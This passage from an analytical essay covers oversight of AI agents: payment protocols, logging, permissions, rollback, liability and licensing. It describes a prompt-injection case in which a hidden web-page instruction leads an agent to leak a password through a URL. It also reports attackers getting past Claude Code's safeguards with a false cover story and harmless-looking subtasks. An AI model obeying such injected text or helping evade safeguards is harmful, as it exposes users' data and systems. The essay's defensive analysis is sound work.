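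Card networks have their own versions of these features. Mastercard gives an agent a token, a substitute card number that the bank can cancel without cancelling the card. Under Visa's protocol, agents present a digital signature when they visit online shops, so a shop can tell an agent that Visa has vetted from a fraudster's bot.

These systems are a partial answer to Breeden's question about how a customer can consent to many purchases by an agent. A $120 limit is an exact check, like a broker's credit limit, but it won't stop the agent from paying $115 for shoes that another shop sells for $80.

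The protocols work only if agent makers, shops and payment companies all adopt them. An agent with a browser and the customer's ordinary card number can still get round them by filling in the checkout form as a person would. A shop could prevent this by refusing agents that don't identify themselves, but it would first have to recognise them, and it would lose some sales. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether the protocols reduce fraud or mistaken purchases. They also cover only purchases, so no card network could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were not buying anything.

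A model's supplier can control a much wider range of actions, at least for agents that depend on its servers. It can close an account, which stops every agent running on it, whatever the agent is doing. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and closed the group's accounts as it found them.

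By then, a few of the break-ins had succeeded. The attackers had told the model they worked for a legitimate security company and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Brokers have the same difficulty detecting spoofing, because each order can look harmless on its own.

An attacker who expects to lose his account can also switch to an openly released model and run it himself. Such models have tended to be months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is six months, a closed model's supplier can deny attackers its newest abilities for only about that long. The delay is still useful, since defenders can use the new model to find and repair weaknesses first. The supplier's checks also remain effective for longer against accidents than against attacks, because a company that wants its purchasing agent to work as intended has little reason to switch models to avoid them.

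*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies could help oversee large deployments when no other company operates the agent for its users. The largest open models need expensive servers, which most people rent rather than buy. However, a cloud company may know only that a customer has rented 50 chips for a month, not what the chips are doing, and a small model can run on a laptop. Oversight through cloud companies would therefore detect large deployments more easily than single agents.

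### Naming the agent and keeping its records

In one of the founding papers on identifying agents, Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assess three ways to get it. An identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring means checking for problems while the agent is working. Activity logs record what the agent did.

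When an agent books a holiday, the airline sees the flight request and the hotel sees the room request. Only the deployer, the company that operates the agent for its users, generally has access to everything the agent read and did. Its log would therefore be the most useful to an investigator and the most intrusive for the traveller. Chan and colleagues do not recommend adopting these measures immediately, and they discuss the risks to privacy and the danger of concentrating power in a few companies.

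Logs could reveal harm that is not visible in any single decision. The paper gives the example of an agent that screens CVs, interviews applicants and decides whom to hire. If it is biased, the worst effects may become apparent only when somebody compares the use of such agents across many companies. An audit trail across companies would make that comparison possible, much as the Consolidated Audit Trail does for share orders.

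An agent can also start other agents to do part of its work, and each of these can malfunction. Stopping the original may leave the others running. When the paper appeared, there was no way to tell when one agent had created another. Unless each agent passed an identifier to the agents it started, the owner would not know which ones to switch off.

The AI Agent Index found that few agents had such identifiers by the end of 2025. Visa's protocol uses a cryptographic signature like ChatGPT Agent's, so other developers may have a reason to adopt one if they want their agents to make payments.

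A dishonest agent can leave the signature off and pass as a person. Identification works in trading because an exchange refuses orders that don't come from a member, whereas most websites are open to anyone. Websites could offer identified agents benefits such as faster access, but they would have to turn unidentified agents away to get the same result as an exchange.

At a forum on 28 October 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig asked whether an AI agent's developer would need to register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, his example was a household appliance that stakes the cryptocurrency Ether (locks up coins to help run the network in return for a payment) and puts the rewards towards groceries.

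He said that the present rules assume a regulator can identify each participant in a market and its financial role. In the refrigerator example, the household owns the coins, a manufacturer sold the machine, and another company may have supplied the model. A signature can prove which refrigerator sent the order, but not which of these three should answer for it. People in the payments industry call identifying the agent "know your agent", after the "know your customer" rules for banks, but a regulator needs to identify both the agent and the person or company behind it.

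The record would also need more detail than an order to buy shares. Zhu and Cai note that even a profitable trading system may be unacceptable if nobody can reconstruct its source, the model version or how someone authorised it. For the refrigerator, the record could include the household's original instruction, the prices the agent saw and the software version that ran that morning.

Selig has not yet proposed answers. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views.

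### Permissions and what they cost

A company can narrow its own agent's range of actions without anyone else's cooperation. It can set a spending limit, let the agent read files but not change them, or allow it to email only people on a list. Software outside the model enforces these rules, so a persuasive argument from the agent makes no difference.

But permissions can fail in combination. Suppose an agent is allowed to read the company's files and open web pages, but not to send email. An attacker hides an instruction in a page the agent visits, telling it to find the customer database password in the files and open a web address that contains it. Opening the address sends the password to the attacker's server, even though both actions were permitted and neither looked like sending a message.

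An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft, so the owner can leave the agent fairly broad powers in one job, provided that they don't include all three.

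In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich tested a related design called CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads emails and web pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against a set of rules before the agent acts. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

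That drawback seems small in this test, which consisted of office tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers, where a plan written in advance usually works. It would probably be larger in tasks where what the agent reads should change the plan.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent places 200 orders a week and may buy only from 20 approved suppliers. If 5% of the orders are for items that none of these suppliers has in stock, the agent has to ask a person about ten orders a week, which is manageable. But if the company wanted the agent to find cheaper suppliers, the agent would have to ask a person before buying from any new ones it found.

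A narrow action space has no such drawback in stock trading, because handling orders is a trading algorithm's whole job. But people use general agents largely for tasks whose steps they don't want to specify in advance, so they will be tempted to loosen the limits, as many users of Claude Code did.

Zhu and Cai recommend controls in proportion to an AI system's trading authority, which would also be sensible for general agents. An agent that only researches suppliers needs few limits. One that drafts orders for a person to send needs a few more, and one that sends them itself needs a spending cap and a log. The owner could keep the tightest limits for the most damaging actions, but she would have to decide which those are, and for a new kind of job she may find out only after a mistake.

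### Undoing what an agent has done

Actions are easiest to reverse inside the owner's systems. In September 2025 Anthropic added a rewind feature to Claude Code, which saves a project's files before the agent edits them so that the user can restore them. At launch, the feature covered only changes that the agent made with its editing tools. If the agent deleted a folder by running a command, the user needed a separate backup to restore it.

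Other software has long had similar features. A database can discard a group of changes before making them permanent, and some email programs hold a message for up to 30 seconds in case the sender reconsiders. An agent's developer can build on these without anyone's permission.

Restoring the data does not always undo the effects of an agent's mistake. Suppose an agent changes the price of a camera from $500 to $50, and 60 customers buy one within an hour. The shop can correct the price in a second, but it must then either lose $27,000 by honouring the orders or anger the customers by trying to cancel them. An online shop could reserve the right to cancel such orders in its terms of sale, as exchanges do in their rules, although consumer law might limit its use of that right.

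An agent that books the wrong hotel room may be able to cancel it for a fee. Cancelling might cost $40, which is a bit like selling mistakenly bought shares at a small loss. The hotel decides whether to allow a cancellation, so a tool for undoing an agent's actions depends on the cooperation of everyone the agent has dealt with.

A disclosed secret is worse because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The owner can make a leaked password or card number worthless by changing or cancelling it, but she can't do that with a medical record or the plans for a new product. To prevent the disclosure of this kind of information, the agent's owner has to keep the agent away from either the information or anyone the agent could send it to.

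Someone also has to notice the mistake while the saved copy still exists. A company that keeps copies for 30 days can't use them to recover a deleted file if it discovers the deletion three months later. Undo tools may even make owners less watchful, since they have less reason to check an agent's actions if they believe they can reverse them.

### Who pays for the harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving this would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The court can also order the maker to disclose evidence. These provisions would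 help people harmed by an AI agent, who will rarely be able to explain what went wrong inside the model.

The types of harm the directive covers are a poor match for what agents mostly do. A person can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss or corruption of data that she doesn't use for work. She may have a claim if an agent destroys the only copies of her family photographs, but she has none under the directive if it spends $2,000 of her savings on worthless shares, because purely financial losses are not covered. Companies cannot claim under it.

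The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model for free would not be liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells could be.

California took a narrower step with AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue that the AI did so autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

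This removes a bad excuse but doesn't settle who should pay. When an agent on a business platform harms a customer, the model's supplier can blame the platform, the platform can blame the business that wrote the instructions, and the business can blame the model. A court would have to decide who is liable case by case. The SEC's market access rule avoids most of this dispute by making the broker responsible in advance for the checks.

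Both laws are too recent for anyone to know whether they make companies more careful. They also depend on finding a defendant who can pay, which is the weakness Shavell identified in liability generally.

### Registers and licences

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) proposes registers, licences and automatic shutoffs for algorithms that could harm people by interacting with one another. Chiodo and Müller describe it as an early concept paper and do not specify how large or dangerous a system would have to be for these rules to apply.

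Their argument starts from the number of pairs of systems that could interact. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 systems but only 1,225 among 50, so halving the number of systems removes about three-quarters of the pairs. They conclude that dealing with 70% of systems would deal with 91% of the collisions, and that a register of government systems alone could be worthwhile. If those were 10% of the total, interactions between unregistered systems would fall by 19%.

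The arithmetic is correct if controlling one of the two systems is enough to make an interaction safe. That is plausible for a shutoff, since one of the two booksellers ended the spiral by turning off its program. But a register helps people foresee a collision mainly if it lists both systems. If 70 of the 100 systems are registered, both systems are listed in 2,415 pairs, or 49%. If only 10 are registered, that falls to about 1%. Chiodo and Müller also acknowledge that some interactions are more dangerous than others.

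The shutoff they describe would automatically stop a system that suddenly did far more than usual. They suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital, whose faulty software they estimate was trading about $29 million a minute. But Knight, one of the largest traders in US shares, normally handled about $20 billion a day, or roughly $50 million a minute, so applying that limit to the whole firm would have stopped its ordinary business. The limit could have worked for a single program meant to trade much less, but someone would have had to know that program's normal level, just as brokers need to know each customer's normal level to set credit limits.

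A licence could apply to a company, its directors or the individuals who write or operate the algorithms. Applicants would have to pass a test, and an authority could withdraw a licence if the holder's system caused harm. Chiodo and Müller think licensing would be cheap enough to apply widely, including to small developers whom regulators would otherwise never notice.

This proposal is difficult to apply to the Calgary hydrologist who used Claude Code to write a trading platform. An authority would have to decide whether the hydrologist, Anthropic or both needed a licence. If everybody who gives an agent an ambitious instruction needed one, the authority would have to license a large share of computer users.

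Licensing also requires someone who can turn away unlicensed people, as an exchange does. Nothing prevents an unlicensed person from running a program on a home computer, but a payment network could refuse to serve that person's agents. Licensing people to let agents spend money therefore looks much more practical than licensing them to write algorithms.

### Whether to copy the rules for trading

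Azzutti argues that the EU may have written better rules for AI than for trading. He compares the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems with MiFID II, the EU directive that governs investment firms, and finds the AI Act more detailed on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight. If he is right, treating the trading rules as the standard that rules for agents should reach would be a mistake.

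His comparison assumes that trading should count as high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include it. He also compares the Act with Article 17(2) of MiFID II, which mainly covers what a firm must tell its regulator. The detailed duties to test programs, monitor them and install kill switches are in RTS 6. The two laws may therefore be closer in detail than his comparison suggests.

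His comparison shows that the trading rules he examines apply to the firm that uses the program, while the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply mainly to the provider. One set of duties is enough when a trading firm writes its own program, but a general agent usually has a separate provider and user, each of whom controls things the other can't. A rule copied from trading would require the user to test a model it can't inspect, and a rule only for the provider wouldn't cover the permissions the user gave the agent.

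Azzutti would rank financial AI systems by their methods, capability and materiality, meaning roughly how much depends on them. He accepts that regulators would have to do this without legal ambiguity. Ranking a general agent that clearly is harder, because the same agent might both summarise newsletters and move money.

US bank regulators have so far declined to extend one of their main frameworks to agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaces 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of quantitative models. It recommends testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards, keeping an inventory of them and having independent experts challenge them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still applies to other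 AI models.

The exclusion of agents is narrow. The guidance is not binding on banks even for the models it covers, and in the footnote the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls an agent needs. The agencies' only stated reason for the exclusion is that agents are new, so they have not ruled that the principles are unsuitable for agents.

Some of the principles would be hard to apply to general agents, however. The guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with what happened. A bank can do this if a model predicts that 3% of loans will default, but there is no equivalent number for an agent that answers customers' letters. The guidance also warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, but general agents appeal to people because they can do jobs nobody listed beforehand.

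The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks and issued the guidance with the Federal Reserve, said the agencies planned to ask banks about their use of AI agents "in the near future". The request was still only planned in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA.
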